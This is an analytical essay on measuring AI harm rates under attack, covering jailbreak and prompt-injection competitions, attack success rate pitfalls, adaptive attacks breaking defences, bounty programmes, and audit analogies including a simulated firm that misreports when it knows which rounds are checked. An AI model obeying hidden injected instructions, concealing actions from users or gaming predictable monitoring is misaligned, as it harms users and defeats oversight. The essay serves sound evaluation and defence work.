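Suppose a company draws 30,000 outputs at random from a model's trial period and finds none of them harmful. The 95 percent upper confidence bound on the harm rate is 1 in 10,000. After the full release, someone discovers an input that gets a harmful reply 30 percent of the time and posts it online. It spreads until it makes up 0.1 percent of requests. The input then adds 0.001 × 0.3 to the harm rate, or 3 in 10,000, which is three times the upper bound.

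The sample was sound, and the model has not changed. It would have answered that input harmfully 30 percent of the time during the trial too, but nobody sent it. The harm rate rose because the population changed. A larger sample would not have helped. With 3 million clean outputs, the bound would have been 1 in a million, and the new harm rate would be 300 times that. A higher confidence level would not have helped either, because it allows only for an unlucky sample.

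An input can raise the harm rate even if it is rare. If it produces harmful output 30 percent of the time and makes up 1 in 3,000 requests, it adds 1 harmful output per 10,000 requests.

A fresh sample of 30,000 outputs would reveal the change, because it should contain about nine harmful ones and the chance of finding none is about 1 in 8,000. But if the model produces 10 million outputs a day, the input causes 3,000 harmful ones daily, so a company that samples once a week could have 21,000 before it notices.

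### Attempts that build on one another

Red-teamers learn from each attempt and from other people, so their results are not independent. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. For one kind of AI agent, the success rate was 4.82 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 4.68 to 4.96 percent. That interval would be correct for about 90,000 independent attempts.

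A few skilled participants disproportionately influenced the results, and participants could adapt an attack that had worked on one model for use on another. If the 464 participants had each made the same number of those 90,000 attempts, and results from the same person had a correlation of only 0.05, the design effect would be about 10.7 and the interval would run from about 4.4 to 5.3 percent. Unequal numbers of attempts would widen the interval further, and even a correct interval would apply only to similar attackers.

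The success rate can also change during the search. Suppose a red-teamer fails 200 times, finds a wording that works, and succeeds in 30 of the next 100 attempts. The overall success rate is 10 percent, but it was zero before the discovery and 30 percent after it. If the red-teamer had stopped after 200 attempts, the overall rate would have been 0 percent. If they had continued to 1,000 attempts at the new rate, it would have been about 24 percent.

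In the competition, successes accumulated fairly steadily, which suggests the rate was stable overall. But for several models, successes came faster between about 4,000 and 9,000 attempts. Dziemian and colleagues think participants may have discovered effective attacks at that point and reused them.

### What an attack success rate is a share of

Red-teamers often report an attack success rate, which looks like a harm rate because both are percentages. The denominator of a harm rate is all the model's outputs in a stated use and period, but an attack success rate has no natural denominator, so red-teamers have to construct one.

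*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) examines how researchers calculate the "attack success rate" for jailbreaks, which are attacks that get around a model's safeguards. The paper points out that the name is misleading, because the figure usually gives the share of goals the attacker achieved, such as obtaining a plan for a particular fraud, not the share of attacks that succeeded. The rate then depends on which goals the researchers chose, what the attackers knew and could do, how many attempts they had, who judged success, and how the researchers combined several attempts into one result.

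In their view, two rates are comparable only if both estimate the same kind of quantity and both estimates are accurate. They illustrate the first condition with a medical trial, which could not show that a new treatment is better by comparing two-year survival on it with three-year survival on the old one.

Chouldechova and colleagues examine a case in which a research team reported a success rate of 89 percent for its own attack method and 31 percent for a rival method against the same model. The team generated one reply per goal with the rival method but 392 with its own, from which the most harmful-looking was selected. If each reply has a 1 percent chance of being harmful, 392 replies give a 98 percent chance of at least one harmful reply.

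The choice of requests can also distort the attack success rate. One widely used set contains 160 supposedly harmful requests, ten of them about political activities. Chouldechova and colleagues compared those ten with the policy they were meant to violate. One clearly violated it, seven were borderline, and two were clearly allowed. Answering the two allowed requests would raise a model's attack success rate without violating the policy.

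The choice of grader can make an even larger difference. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, ran eight attacks on three small models, using 50 harmful requests. One attack succeeded in 144 of 150 cases (96 percent) when a program counted any reply without a refusal phrase as a success, but in four (2.7 percent) when a language model checked whether the reply was specific and convincing. The attack ranked first of the eight when graded by the program and last when graded by the language model. The researchers read 50 of the replies and found that 31 merely restated the request.

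A grader that makes different mistakes on different models can distort a comparison of their success rates, as it can with harm rates. In a calculation by Chouldechova and colleagues, two models with the same true success rate of 50 percent have measured rates of 60 and 46 percent, even though the grader grades about 80 percent of each model's replies correctly.

### One attempt or a hundred

If an attacker has a chance p of achieving a goal on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is:

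1 − (1 − p)^k

The effect on the overall rate depends on how p varies from goal to goal. The table shows three models that all have a success rate of 1 percent when the attacker gets one attempt at each of 100 goals.

| Chance of success per attempt | 1 attempt per goal | 10 attempts | 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 percent for every goal | 1% | 9.6% | 63% |
| 10 percent for ten goals, zero for the rest | 1% | 6.5% | 10% |
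| 100 percent for one goal, zero for the rest | 1% | 1% | 1% |

A test with one attempt per goal could not distinguish these models, but an attacker who kept trying would achieve 63 of the goals against the first model and only one against the third.

Counting a goal as achieved if any attempt works is appropriate when an attacker needs to succeed only once. *The Great Pretender* (2026) studies the opposite rule, which counts a goal only if every attempt works, to measure how reliable an attack is. Under that rule, the success rate falls as the number of attempts rises. If an attack has a 30 percent chance of working on each of ten attempts, its success rate is 97 percent under the first rule and about 0.0006 percent under the second.

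Nguyen and colleagues also measured the effect of repetition without any jailbreak. They sent Llama 2 each of the 50 requests in its original wording. With one reply per request, none of their graders found a success. With 100 replies per request, the stricter grader counted successes for half the requests, and the refusal-phrase program counted them for all 50. Some of these replies were incoherent or off topic, and the researchers warn that choosing among many replies can amplify a grader's false alarms.

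The number of attempts can change which attack looks stronger. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared two attacks on GPT-4.1-mini. The attack that did worse with a single attempt was ahead by the fifteenth.

Feng and colleagues therefore predict the success rate for many attempts from a smaller test. They assume that the chance of success varies between goals according to a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves for values between 0 and 1. For large numbers of attempts, the share of goals that the attacker has not achieved then shrinks in a regular way:

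share unachieved after N attempts ≈ share unachieved after n attempts × (n/N)^α

The tester estimates α from the spread of results across goals. If the attacker achieves 40 percent of goals in 100 attempts and α is 0.3, the forecast for 1,000 attempts is 1 − 0.6 × (0.1)^0.3, or about 70 percent. In the experiments, such forecasts were off by an average of 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for a simpler method. But each estimate of α applies only to one combination of goals, attacker, model and grader. A tester who changes any of them has to estimate α again, and can't estimate it for an attack that hasn't been invented yet.

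### What large public competitions found

Competitions are the largest red-teaming exercises with published results, and they come closest to a crowd of real attackers. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a four-week competition held in March and April 2025, with $171,800 in prizes. Almost 2,000 people tried about 1.8 million times to make AI agents break their rules in 44 simulated workplaces and other settings. More than 62,000 attempts succeeded, and all 22 models behind the agents failed on every type of target behaviour.

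Those figures give a success rate of about 3.4 percent per attempt. The paper's overall average is 12.7 percent because it is measured per user session, not per attempt. The average is 5.7 percent for attacks typed directly into a chat and 27.1 percent for indirect prompt injection, in which the attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads, such as an email or a web page. A company could truthfully quote any of these four percentages.

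The organisers then replayed a selection of successful attacks against 19 models. With one attempt per behaviour, the models broke the rules for 20 to 60 percent of behaviours. With ten attempts, the figure approached 100 percent for most models. The attacks also worked on two models that had not been in the competition, so a model may be vulnerable on its first day to attacks developed against other models.

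The competition that Dziemian and colleagues describe covered only indirect prompt injection. It was a harder test because the agent had to carry out a harmful action and, in most scenarios, conceal this from the user in its final reply. Participants succeeded 8,648 times, or in about 3.2 percent of attempts. The success rate ranged from 0.5 percent for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

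According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, Gray Swan, the security firm that ran both competitions, also tested Claude Opus 4.5 on a benchmark of strong attacks. Together the two sources give six success rates for indirect attacks or prompt injections on the model.

| What the rate counts | Success rate |
|---|---|
| All attempts against the model in the competition (Dziemian and colleagues) | 0.5% |
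| Replayed attacks that had worked on at least one model (Dziemian and colleagues) | 2.5% |
| Benchmark, one attempt (The Decoder) | 4.7% |
| Benchmark, ten attempts (The Decoder) | 33.6% |
| Competition goals that anyone achieved at least once (Dziemian and colleagues) | 35.1% |
| Benchmark, 100 attempts (The Decoder) | 63% |

The highest figure is 126 times the lowest. The benchmark figures also show that some goals are much harder than others. If every attempt had the same 4.7 percent chance of success, at least one of 100 attempts would succeed about 99 percent of the time, not 63 percent.

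Attacks that worked on strong models were the most likely to work on others. Dziemian and colleagues replayed 44 attacks that had worked on Claude Opus 4.5, and between 44 and 81 percent of them worked on each of the other models. Attacks that had worked on the weakest models rarely worked on the strongest. When they repeated attacks on the Claude and GPT models where those attacks had first succeeded, at least half worked again. An attack with a 30 percent success rate, like the one in the spreading-input example, is therefore realistic.

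A single participant contributed a group of 63 nearly identical attacks that worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. Other people can use an attack that general with very little adjustment.

Dziemian and colleagues describe their rates as an upper bound on how vulnerable the models are in a single exchange, not as a measure of security in real deployments. They reason that participants could see the whole conversation and knew exactly which action to cause, advantages that real attackers seldom have. That argument is reasonable, but it doesn't make the rates statistical upper bounds, because more skilled participants, or the same ones with another month, might have succeeded more often.

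*Breaking Guardrails, Facing Walls* (Bozdemir, Bertollo and Burgess, 2025) analyses another contest, a ten-day event in September 2025 in which 217 active players tried 11 challenges. It reports results by player instead of by attempt. About 98 percent of players completed the first challenge and 34 percent completed the last. That 34 percent is about 74 people, and after a model's release any one of them could publish the method.

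### Fixed attacks and attackers who adapt

Developers often test a defence on a fixed list of known attacks. This resembles an audit, since anyone can repeat the count on the same list. But real attackers can study the defence first and then design an attack to get past it.

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, compared fixed attacks with adaptive ones on 12 published defences. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero. Attacks adapted to each defence and run with plenty of computing power succeeded more than 90 percent of the time against most of the 12. Two defences that let through as few as 1 percent of fixed attacks let through more than 95 percent of adaptive ones, and a third went from 2 to 96 percent. One of the more resistant defences still failed 71 percent of the time.

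The low rates were accurate for the attacks on the list. Testing more attacks of the same kind would have narrowed the confidence interval around 1 percent but given no information about the 95 percent.

Knowing how the defence worked helped attackers, but they did not always need to know. Against one defence that relies on a secret check, the automated attack succeeded 76 percent of the time with no knowledge of the check and 95 percent with full knowledge. The researchers also held a contest with more than 500 participants. On a selected set of scenarios, the automated attack succeeded in 69 percent, while at least one participant succeeded in every scenario. This comparison somewhat favours the participants, because only one of them had to succeed.

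Nasr and colleagues showed that the 12 defences can fail, which the original tests had given readers reason to doubt. Their results do not rank the defences, because the team tested them on different benchmarks and did not try to measure how much effort an attack takes.

AI4I (2026), an Italian research institute, found a similar pattern when it ran automated attacks on two of Anthropic's models. Fixed attack templates succeeded at most 0.2 percent of the time in roughly 50,000 attempts against each model. Almost all the confirmed successes came from attacks in which another model revised its request after each refusal, and these usually worked within one or two revisions.

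AI4I argues that with millions of interactions a day, a success rate like the one it measured would mean a steady stream of harmful outputs. As with a hand-written prompt set, the number of harmful outputs depends on how many of the interactions are attacks. The red team can measure how often attacks succeed, but the attacks that reach the deployed model can be counted only from the log.

### Proof that a failure exists

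Many red-teamers would reply to this criticism that they want to find out whether and how a model can fail, so that the company can fix it, rather than measure how often it fails. A single success is enough to reveal a failure, no matter how the red-teamer chose the input. Auditors do the same when they pick out a suspicious payment and examine it individually.

Chouldechova and colleagues exempt red-teaming that serves as an "existence proof" from their argument, and value it for revealing problems nobody had thought to look for. They also quote Anthropic's description of red-teaming as a qualitative approach that can come before automated, quantitative tests. A random sample is bad at finding rare problems. It will almost certainly miss an input that makes up 1 in 100 million requests, whereas a skilled person might find it in an afternoon.

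Once a failure is discovered, the company also knows what to repair. In July 2026 Anthropic brought back two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, after a jailbreak technique had prompted US export controls. Poireault (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* that a new classifier in Fable 5 blocks that technique in more than 99 percent of cases. If a filter blocked the spreading input at the same rate, that input's contribution to the harm rate would fall from 3 in 10,000 to less than 3 in a million. However, the 99 percent figure applies to one technique, and attackers will look for another.

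The reply is a convincing defence of red-teaming, but a less convincing one of the percentages that companies and researchers publish. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* gives two for GPT-5.6 Sol, which failed on about 0.05 percent of direct attacks by OpenAI's automated red-teaming model and on 3.77 percent of indirect attacks in OpenAI's tests. The second figure is about 75 times the first, and TechRepublic says that neither is the probability of a breach in real use. A reader who saw only one of them could easily mistake it for a harm rate.

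Attack success rates are still useful for comparing two versions of a model if the attackers, goals, number of attempts and counting rule stay the same. Even then, the new version may look better only because the attacks were developed against the old one.

A company can also combine a red team's findings with a sample from its log. The red team finds an input and measures how often it produces a harmful output, then the company searches the log to see how often users send it. Multiplying the two rates gives that input's contribution to the harm rate, as in the spreading example. The company has to repeat the search because the input's share of traffic may be zero one week and 0.1 percent the next.

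### When a failed search is evidence of safety

If a red team makes 10,000 attempts and all of them fail, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 3 in 10,000 on the success rate of further attempts by the same attackers using the same methods. This holds only if the attempts were independent. The bound does not apply to the harm rate in ordinary use, or to the success rate of anyone who attacks in a different way.

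When a red team finds no flaw, the result is stronger evidence of safety the more likely the team was to find a flaw if one existed. Suppose a company thinks there is an even chance that its new safeguard has a serious flaw. If the red team would find such a flaw 90 percent of the time, a failed search lowers the probability of a flaw from 50 percent to about 9 percent. If the team would find it only 10 percent of the time, the probability falls to about 47 percent.

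How much a failed attack tells us also depends on how likely the defence was to have a flaw before the test. In the contest that Nasr and colleagues held, the automated attack failed in 31 percent of the scenarios that people managed to break. Suppose that 90 percent of new defences have a flaw, which may be low given the results for the 12 defences. If an automated search that misses 31 percent of flaws finds nothing, there is still about a 74 percent chance that the defence has one. Nasr and colleagues conclude that testing can never prove a defence robust, and that even a serious attempt to break it can at most "fail to prove that the defense is broken".

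A company can test its red team, as it can test an automated audit of conversations, by planting known flaws and counting how many the team finds with its usual time and tools. But planted flaws may be easier to find than those the developers have overlooked.

The red team also has to attack the system that people will use. In September 2026, Anthropic released one model in two forms, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which have different levels of safeguards, according to its *System Card* (2026). Fable 5.1 has extra safeguards for biology and cybersecurity, so a red team that found no harmful outputs from it in those fields would learn little about how Mythos 5.1 behaves in them.

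The setting in which a model is tested can affect the results as much as its safeguards do. VentureBeat reports that prompt injection against Claude Opus 4.6 failed in all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a computer through its graphical interface, with extended reasoning and no added safeguards, the first attempt succeeded 17.8 percent of the time, and the success rate reached 78.6 percent by the 200th attempt. With safeguards, the rate by the 200th attempt was 57.1 percent. A company that had tested only the coding environment would have had no warning that attacks could succeed through the graphical interface.

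The number of failed attempts is a poor guide to how strongly a failed search suggests that a model resists attack. Fifty thousand attempts from a fixed list can be weaker evidence than a few hundred by people who know the defences, can change their approach and have broken similar models before. Even a strong search becomes weaker evidence over time, because it covers only the attacks its participants could think of, and other people will keep looking after release.

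## What can be claimed about a model under attack

Financial auditors also face opponents who adapt, because some of the people whose records they check try to deceive them. Auditors follow a separate standard on fraud, and the board that writes it accepts that they will miss deliberate deception more often than honest mistakes.

### How auditors look for fraud

IAASB's *International Standard on Auditing 240 (Revised)* (2025) distinguishes fraud from error by intent. A clerk who accidentally enters a payment twice has made an error, while one who does it to pocket the second payment has committed fraud. The auditor must obtain reasonable assurance that neither has caused a material misstatement. But IAASB warns that auditors are more likely to miss a material misstatement caused by fraud than one caused by error, and more likely still if managers committed the fraud, because managers can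 alter records and override the controls meant to stop other people.

In an earlier UK version of the standard, FRC attributes the higher risk of missing fraud to forgery, collusion, lies and deliberately unrecorded transactions. In another version, FRC says more cautiously that the risk "may be higher". Random selection doesn't help against any of these, since an auditor who draws a forged invoice will probably accept it.

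IAASB's *The Auditor’s Responsibilities Relating to Fraud in an Audit of Financial Statements* (2025) summarizes the changes in the revised standard, which applies to accounting periods that begin on or after December 15, 2026. The board separated the auditor's duties from the discussion of what an audit cannot do, and made clear that those limits do not justify weak evidence. Before finishing, the auditor must also consider whether the evidence about fraud is sufficient. AI companies could likewise accept that never being able to rule out a new attack does not excuse claims that go beyond their evidence.

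The IAASB also requires auditors to make some of their procedures unpredictable, because people who know what an auditor normally checks can hide fraud more easily. The auditor might visit a branch without notice, change the timing of a test, use a different sampling method or examine an account too small to be material.

Auditors do not always think this way unprompted. *Can strategic reasoning prompts improve auditors' sensitivity to fraud risk?*, a dissertation, studied them in a game with several accounts. Auditors normally concentrate on the accounts most likely to be wrong, which a manager can exploit by misstating one that looks safe. In the game, auditors did concentrate on the "high-risk" accounts. When the experimenter prompted them to consider what managers would expect and do in response, they did more work, and almost all of the extra work went to "low-risk" accounts.

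Suppose an auditor can check 100 items across two large accounts, one considered risky and the other safe, and a manager falsifies 5 percent of the items in one of them. With 90 checks in the risky account and 10 in the safe one, the auditor would miss the fraud about 1 percent of the time if it were in the risky account and 60 percent of the time if it were in the safe one. A manager who knows this will choose the safe account. With 50 checks in each, the auditor would miss the fraud about 8 percent of the time in either account. Similarly, a safety team that runs 90 percent of its tests in English leaves an opening for attackers who write in other languages.

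Auditors may deter fraud by letting managers know that they think strategically. In a study described in Culverhouse College of Business' *Auditors can prevent fraud just by tipping their hand*, managers who learned this were less likely to commit fraud because they saw a higher risk of being caught. A similar warning may not deter an anonymous attacker with a disposable account, who has much less to lose.

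### Errors hidden before the draw

Random selection works against an opponent who has to hide errors before the auditor draws the sample. Election officials rely on this in risk-limiting audits, which check a reported result against paper ballots. *Sublinear Risk-Limiting Audits from Direct Ballot Selection and Statistical Ballot Manifests* (2026) defines the risk limit as the maximum chance, set in advance, that the audit will fail to detect a wrong outcome.

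Suppose computers count 100,000 paper ballots in a two-candidate election and report 55,000 votes for Alice and 45,000 for Bob. If Alice did not really win, the computers must have recorded at least 5,000 of Bob's votes as hers, so at least 5 percent of the electronic records don't match their ballots. Officials draw 59 ballots at random and compare each with its electronic record. If the outcome is wrong, they will find at least one mismatch about 95 percent of the time.

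This is true even if a hacker chose which votes to switch. Whether the hacker spread them across the country or put them all in one town, 5 percent of the records would still be wrong, and officials would be equally likely to draw any of them. If officials find disagreements, they can draw more ballots. According to *Implementing Risk-Limiting Post-Election Audits in California* (2009), the audit either stops early or continues until officials have counted every ballot by hand.

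*New Algorithms and Applications for Risk-Limiting Audits* (2023) lists conditions for the guarantee, including that nobody can alter the paper ballots after voters cast them, that officials know how many ballots there are, and that nobody has tampered with the random draw. Officials generate the starting number for the draw by throwing dice at a public meeting, because a hacker who knew the draw in advance could choose to switch only votes that officials would not check. For the same reason, *Public Evidence from Secret Ballots* (2017) explains, the voting system must commit to its record of each ballot if officials are to compare individual ballots with those records. Officials also check how the ballots have been stored and who has handled them. *Limiting Risk by Turning Manifest Phantoms into Evil Zombies* (2012) calls a risk-limiting audit "mere theater" if there is no strong evidence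 that the paper trail is accurate.

An AI company could protect its logs in a similar way. It could publish a digital fingerprint of last month's log, which would reveal any later change, and then let an outsider generate the random numbers that select the sample. The auditor could compare the number of outputs in the log with an independent count, such as one from billing records. Nobody could then hide harmful outputs by choosing where to put them in the log. The upper bound on last month's harm rate would hold however clever the attacks had been, if the grader recognised the harmful outputs.

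The bound would not apply to next month's outputs. Voting ends before an election audit begins, but people keep attacking a deployed model, and a new attack can spread, as in the earlier example. A claim about future outputs therefore needs either an assumption about attackers or a way to notice when they have changed.

### Separating attacks from ordinary requests

One approach is to divide requests into ordinary ones and attacks. If *a* is the share of requests that are attacks, then:

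total harm rate = (1 − a) × ordinary harm rate + a × attack success rate

The ordinary harm rate comes from a random sample of the log with attacks removed. The attack success rate is the share of individual attempts that work. The table shows total harmful outputs per 100,000 if the ordinary rate is 10 per 100,000.

| Share of requests that are attacks | 1% of attacks succeed | 10% succeed | All succeed |
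|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 10 | 10.1 | 11 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10.1 | 11 | 20 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 11 | 20 | 110 |
| 1 in 100 | 20 | 110 | 1,010 |

The last column requires no red-teaming. Attacks can succeed at most 100 percent of the time, so the total harm rate can never exceed the ordinary rate plus *a*. A company that could keep attacks below 1 in 100,000 requests, perhaps by selling only to vetted customers, would have little need to know how often they succeed.

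A company using this formula could claim that if at most 1 in 10,000 requests is an attack, and at most 30 percent of attacks succeed, at most 13 in 100,000 outputs will be harmful. It could also work backwards from a tolerable rate of harmful outputs to find how common attacks can be. If the tolerable rate is 20 per 100,000 and 30 percent of attacks succeed, attacks can make up about 1 in 3,000 requests before harmful outputs exceed that rate.

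The share of attacks, *a*, is the hardest number to estimate, because attackers choose it and try to look like ordinary users. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic's researchers ran new safeguards against weapons-related jailbreaks on real requests to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in December 2025. The safeguards flagged 1 in 2,000 requests (0.05 percent). That is not an estimate of *a*, even for this kind of attack, because some flagged requests were probably harmless and any attack that got past the safeguards went uncounted.

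The share of attacks and their success rate also tend to rise together, because people repeat and share an attack that works. Multiplying last month's share of attacks by the success rate of a newly discovered attack would therefore understate the risk. Attacks may also cause worse harm than ordinary requests, so a company should apply the formula separately to each tier of severity. For weapon instructions, the ordinary rate may be close to zero, in which case almost all the risk comes from attacks.

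The claim is conditional, so a wave of attacks makes it useless but does not prove it false. A total harm rate clearly above 13 per 100,000 while both conditions held would falsify the claim, because it would mean the company had underestimated the ordinary rate.

### Hours of failed attacks

A company can instead report how long skilled people tried to break the model. If they find a working attack at an average rate of λ per hour, the chance that they find none in T hours is:

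e^(−λT)

The probability of no successes in T hours falls to 5 percent when the success rate λ is about 3/T per hour, which is the rule of three with hours in place of outputs. If attackers have no success in 3,000 hours, the 95 percent upper bound on their success rate is about 1 per 1,000 hours.

Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that 183 people spent more than 3,000 hours over two months attacking a prototype safeguard, for a reward of up to $15,000. They were looking for a universal jailbreak, here meaning a single method that would get detailed answers to all ten forbidden questions about weapons, but none of them found one.

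Anthropic then invited the public to try to make a system that used the same technique answer eight questions about chemical weapons. In a week, 339 people spent about 3,700 hours trying. Four succeeded on all eight questions, and Anthropic judged that one of the four had used a universal jailbreak. The table adds the results for the safeguards that Cunningham and colleagues tested for Claude Sonnet 4.5. They also counted "high-risk vulnerabilities", attacks that made the model answer at least six of eight questions in at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

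| Test | Hours | Successes | Upper bound per 1,000 hours, 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prototype, universal jailbreaks (Anthropic) | 3,000 | 0 | 1.0 |
| Public demo, universal jailbreaks (Anthropic) | 3,700 | 1 | 1.3 |
| Public demo, people who passed all eight questions (Anthropic) | 3,700 | 4 | 2.5 |
| Sonnet 4.5 safeguards, universal jailbreaks (Cunningham and colleagues) | 1,736 | 0 | 1.7 |
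| Sonnet 4.5 safeguards, high-risk vulnerabilities (Cunningham and colleagues) | 1,736 | 1 | 2.7 |

After the first test, Anthropic could have said that people recruited through a bounty of up to $15,000 find at most about one universal jailbreak per 1,000 hours of work. One success in the demo would not contradict this claim, even if the two systems had been identical, because the bound allows for 3.7 successes in 3,700 hours. It would take about seven successes in another 3,000 hours to cast serious doubt on it. Many readers would interpret the first result as the much stronger claim that no universal jailbreak exists, which a single success would disprove.

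A rate of 1 successful attack per 1,000 hours isn't very reassuring, because ten people working full time for a month would have about an 80 percent chance of at least one success. To lower the upper bound to 1 per 100,000 hours, a company would need 300,000 hours of attacks without a success, or about 150 years of full-time work.

Even the number of hours is uncertain. The research paper behind Anthropic's announcement, also called *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), estimates 4,720 hours for the first test, with a 90 percent confidence interval from 3,242 to 7,417. Across that interval, the upper bound would range from 0.4 to 0.9 per 1,000 hours. The researchers calibrated the estimate against participants' self-reported hours, which they warn may make the estimate too high.

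The calculation also assumes that attackers are as likely to succeed in their first hour as in their hundredth. In the demo, nobody passed all eight questions in the first five days, but four people did in the last two. If effort had been constant and each success equally likely on any day, the chance of all four falling in those two days would have been less than 1 percent. More likely, people learned as they went.

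If attackers need time to learn, the total number of hours matters less than how long each person spends. The 183 people in the first test spent 3,000 hours in total, or about 16 each, although some presumably spent much more. In the tests by Cunningham and colleagues, the one high-risk vulnerability in the Sonnet 4.5 safeguards took 30 hours to find, and the one universal jailbreak against an earlier design took 100 hours. Ten people working for 300 hours each would therefore test such a system better than 183 people working for 16 hours each.

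Pay affects who takes part. At a rate of 1 success per 1,000 hours, a $15,000 reward averages $15 an hour, excluding smaller payments for partial success. A skilled security researcher can earn far more elsewhere, and a criminal group or a government may value a working attack at much more than $15,000. OpenAI (2026) raised its own reward for a universal jailbreak on biological risks from $25,000 to $50,000 in July 2026, which should attract more effort.

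Bounty participants also have little reason to share what they discover. In OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026), the $25,000 reward went to the first person to succeed, and participants had to keep their findings confidential. Real attackers can combine partial discoveries, and once one of them publishes a complete method, other people can use it in minutes. The rate of discovery is therefore a very poor predictor of how often people will use an attack afterwards.

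In other ways, a bounty is a harder test of the model than real use would be. Anthropic points out that its demo graded answers automatically, so participants immediately knew whether an attack had worked, whereas a real attacker would have to test the instructions. Anthropic also left the safeguards unchanged during the demo, while in real use it could investigate suspicious users and repair weaknesses.

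The claim must therefore include the phrase "attackers like those recruited". Cunningham and colleagues also tested an intermediate design, and people in their bounty programme found no universal jailbreak in 569,000 queries. Experts outside the programme found some universal jailbreaks, using automated tools and substantial effort. Hours of work are also a less informative measure of effort when one person can direct hundreds of automated attackers, so companies should also report the number of queries and the tools used.

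Comparisons between systems need the same care. Cunningham and colleagues found 13 high-risk vulnerabilities in 695,000 queries to an older design and one in 198,000 queries to the Sonnet 4.5 safeguards, so the older design's rate was nearly four times as high. But if the new safeguards had the same rate as the older design, the second test would still find at most one vulnerability about 12 percent of the time. The researchers also changed some of the questions and rewards between the two tests. The new safeguards are probably better, but these counts alone are not enough to establish that at the usual 95 percent confidence level.

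The definition of a successful attack matters just as much. In June 2026 Anthropic said that testers had spent thousands of hours on Fable 5's safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak. On June 12 the US government imposed export controls that led Anthropic to withdraw the model. Willison (2026) quotes Anthropic as describing the attack that prompted the controls as a "narrow, non-universal jailbreak", which consisted of asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. Anthropic's claim about universal jailbreaks was still true, but it did not cover the kind of attack that worried the government.

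### A list of known attacks

A company can avoid assumptions about attackers' skill by limiting its claim to a named list of attacks. Anthropic generated 10,000 jailbreak prompts, including many of the most effective known attacks, and tried them on Claude 3.5 Sonnet with and without new safeguards. The prompts succeeded 86 percent of the time without the safeguards and 4.4 percent with them.

This supports a statement such as "On this list of 10,000 attacks, this version of the system gave harmful answers to 4.4 percent." The statement requires only that the grader was accurate and that the company tested the system that people use. Anyone with the list and access to the same system could disprove it by repeating the test and getting a clearly different result.

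If the company treats the 10,000 prompts as a random sample of what its generator can produce, the upper bound for new prompts from that generator is just under 5 percent. The bound does not apply to prompts from other sources, which attackers will also use. Attackers have broken defences that blocked nearly every attack on a fixed list.

A list is more useful for checking whether a company has fixed old problems. *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11* (Hall, 2026) reports how many jailbreaks already known to the security firm 0DIN still worked on successive Anthropic models. The number fell from 130 for Opus 4.7 to 91 for Opus 4.8 and 11 for Fable 5. The last figure is a minimum, because Anthropic suspended access before 0DIN had finished testing. 0DIN deals in jailbreaks and has an interest in making them sound important, but the trend it reports favours Anthropic.

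Publishing the list lets outsiders check the claim, but it also lets developers train a model to refuse those exact prompts. An auditor could keep the list secret and publish only its digital fingerprint before the test. This would prevent the developer from preparing for the list and the auditor from changing it after seeing the results.

### Sampling that continues after release

A company that keeps drawing random samples from its log does not have to predict what attackers will do. Each week's outputs become a closed population when the week ends, so the company can make a claim about that week and then decide whether to renew the claim.

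Suppose the tolerable rate is 1 in 10,000. The company grades about 63,000 randomly chosen outputs each week and renews the claim only if no more than two are harmful. A model with a true harm rate of 1 in 100,000 passes about 97 percent of the time. If an attack then spreads and adds 3 harmful outputs per 10,000, the next full week's sample should contain about 20, and the company will almost certainly withdraw the claim.

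The company can react faster by grading 9,000 outputs a day and counting the harmful ones over the most recent seven days. For the same amount of grading, it would have about a 65 percent chance of withdrawing the claim by the end of the attack's first full day and 94 percent by the end of the second. Checking daily gives it more chances to reach a wrong conclusion, which it can correct for with anytime-valid methods and a larger sample. It would also need automated graders, since 63,000 outputs a week at two minutes each is full-time work for about 50 people.

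If an outside auditor does the sampling, the company must not know when it will happen. Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *A Benchmark for Strategic Auditee Gaming Under Continuous Compliance Monitoring*, simulated a company that reports a figure to a regulator in 12 rounds, some of which an auditor checks. When the company knew which rounds would be checked, it could report honestly in those and shift its figure by 5 percentage points in all the others without the auditor seeing a discrepancy. A rule that increased checks after a suspicious result did not help, because the auditor never saw one. The company could no longer do this when the auditor chose the rounds at random and kept them secret. If a company misreports in three of 12 rounds and the auditor checks four chosen this way, the chance of checking at least one of the three is about 75 percent.

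Their simulated firm could also hide a false figure by supplying less data. With a true figure of around 40 percent, the auditor's margin of error is about 3 percentage points for 1,000 items but nearly 10 for 100, so a 5-point misstatement goes unnoticed in the smaller sample. The auditor can prevent this by requiring a minimum sample size. Burnat and Davidson did not model what firms gain from cheating, so their results show which tricks can work but not how often firms would try them.

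The company should decide in advance what else would make it withdraw the claim. A draft scale from Anthropic could provide one trigger. It rates cybersecurity jailbreaks from 0 to 4 according to how much they add to an attacker's abilities, how many tasks they work on, and how easy they are to use and to find. A published jailbreak gets the full score for being easy to find, so its rating can rise when it becomes public, even though the model has not changed. Raters may raise the calculated level but may not lower it. A company could promise to withdraw its claim whenever an outside expert rates a new jailbreak at level 3 or above.

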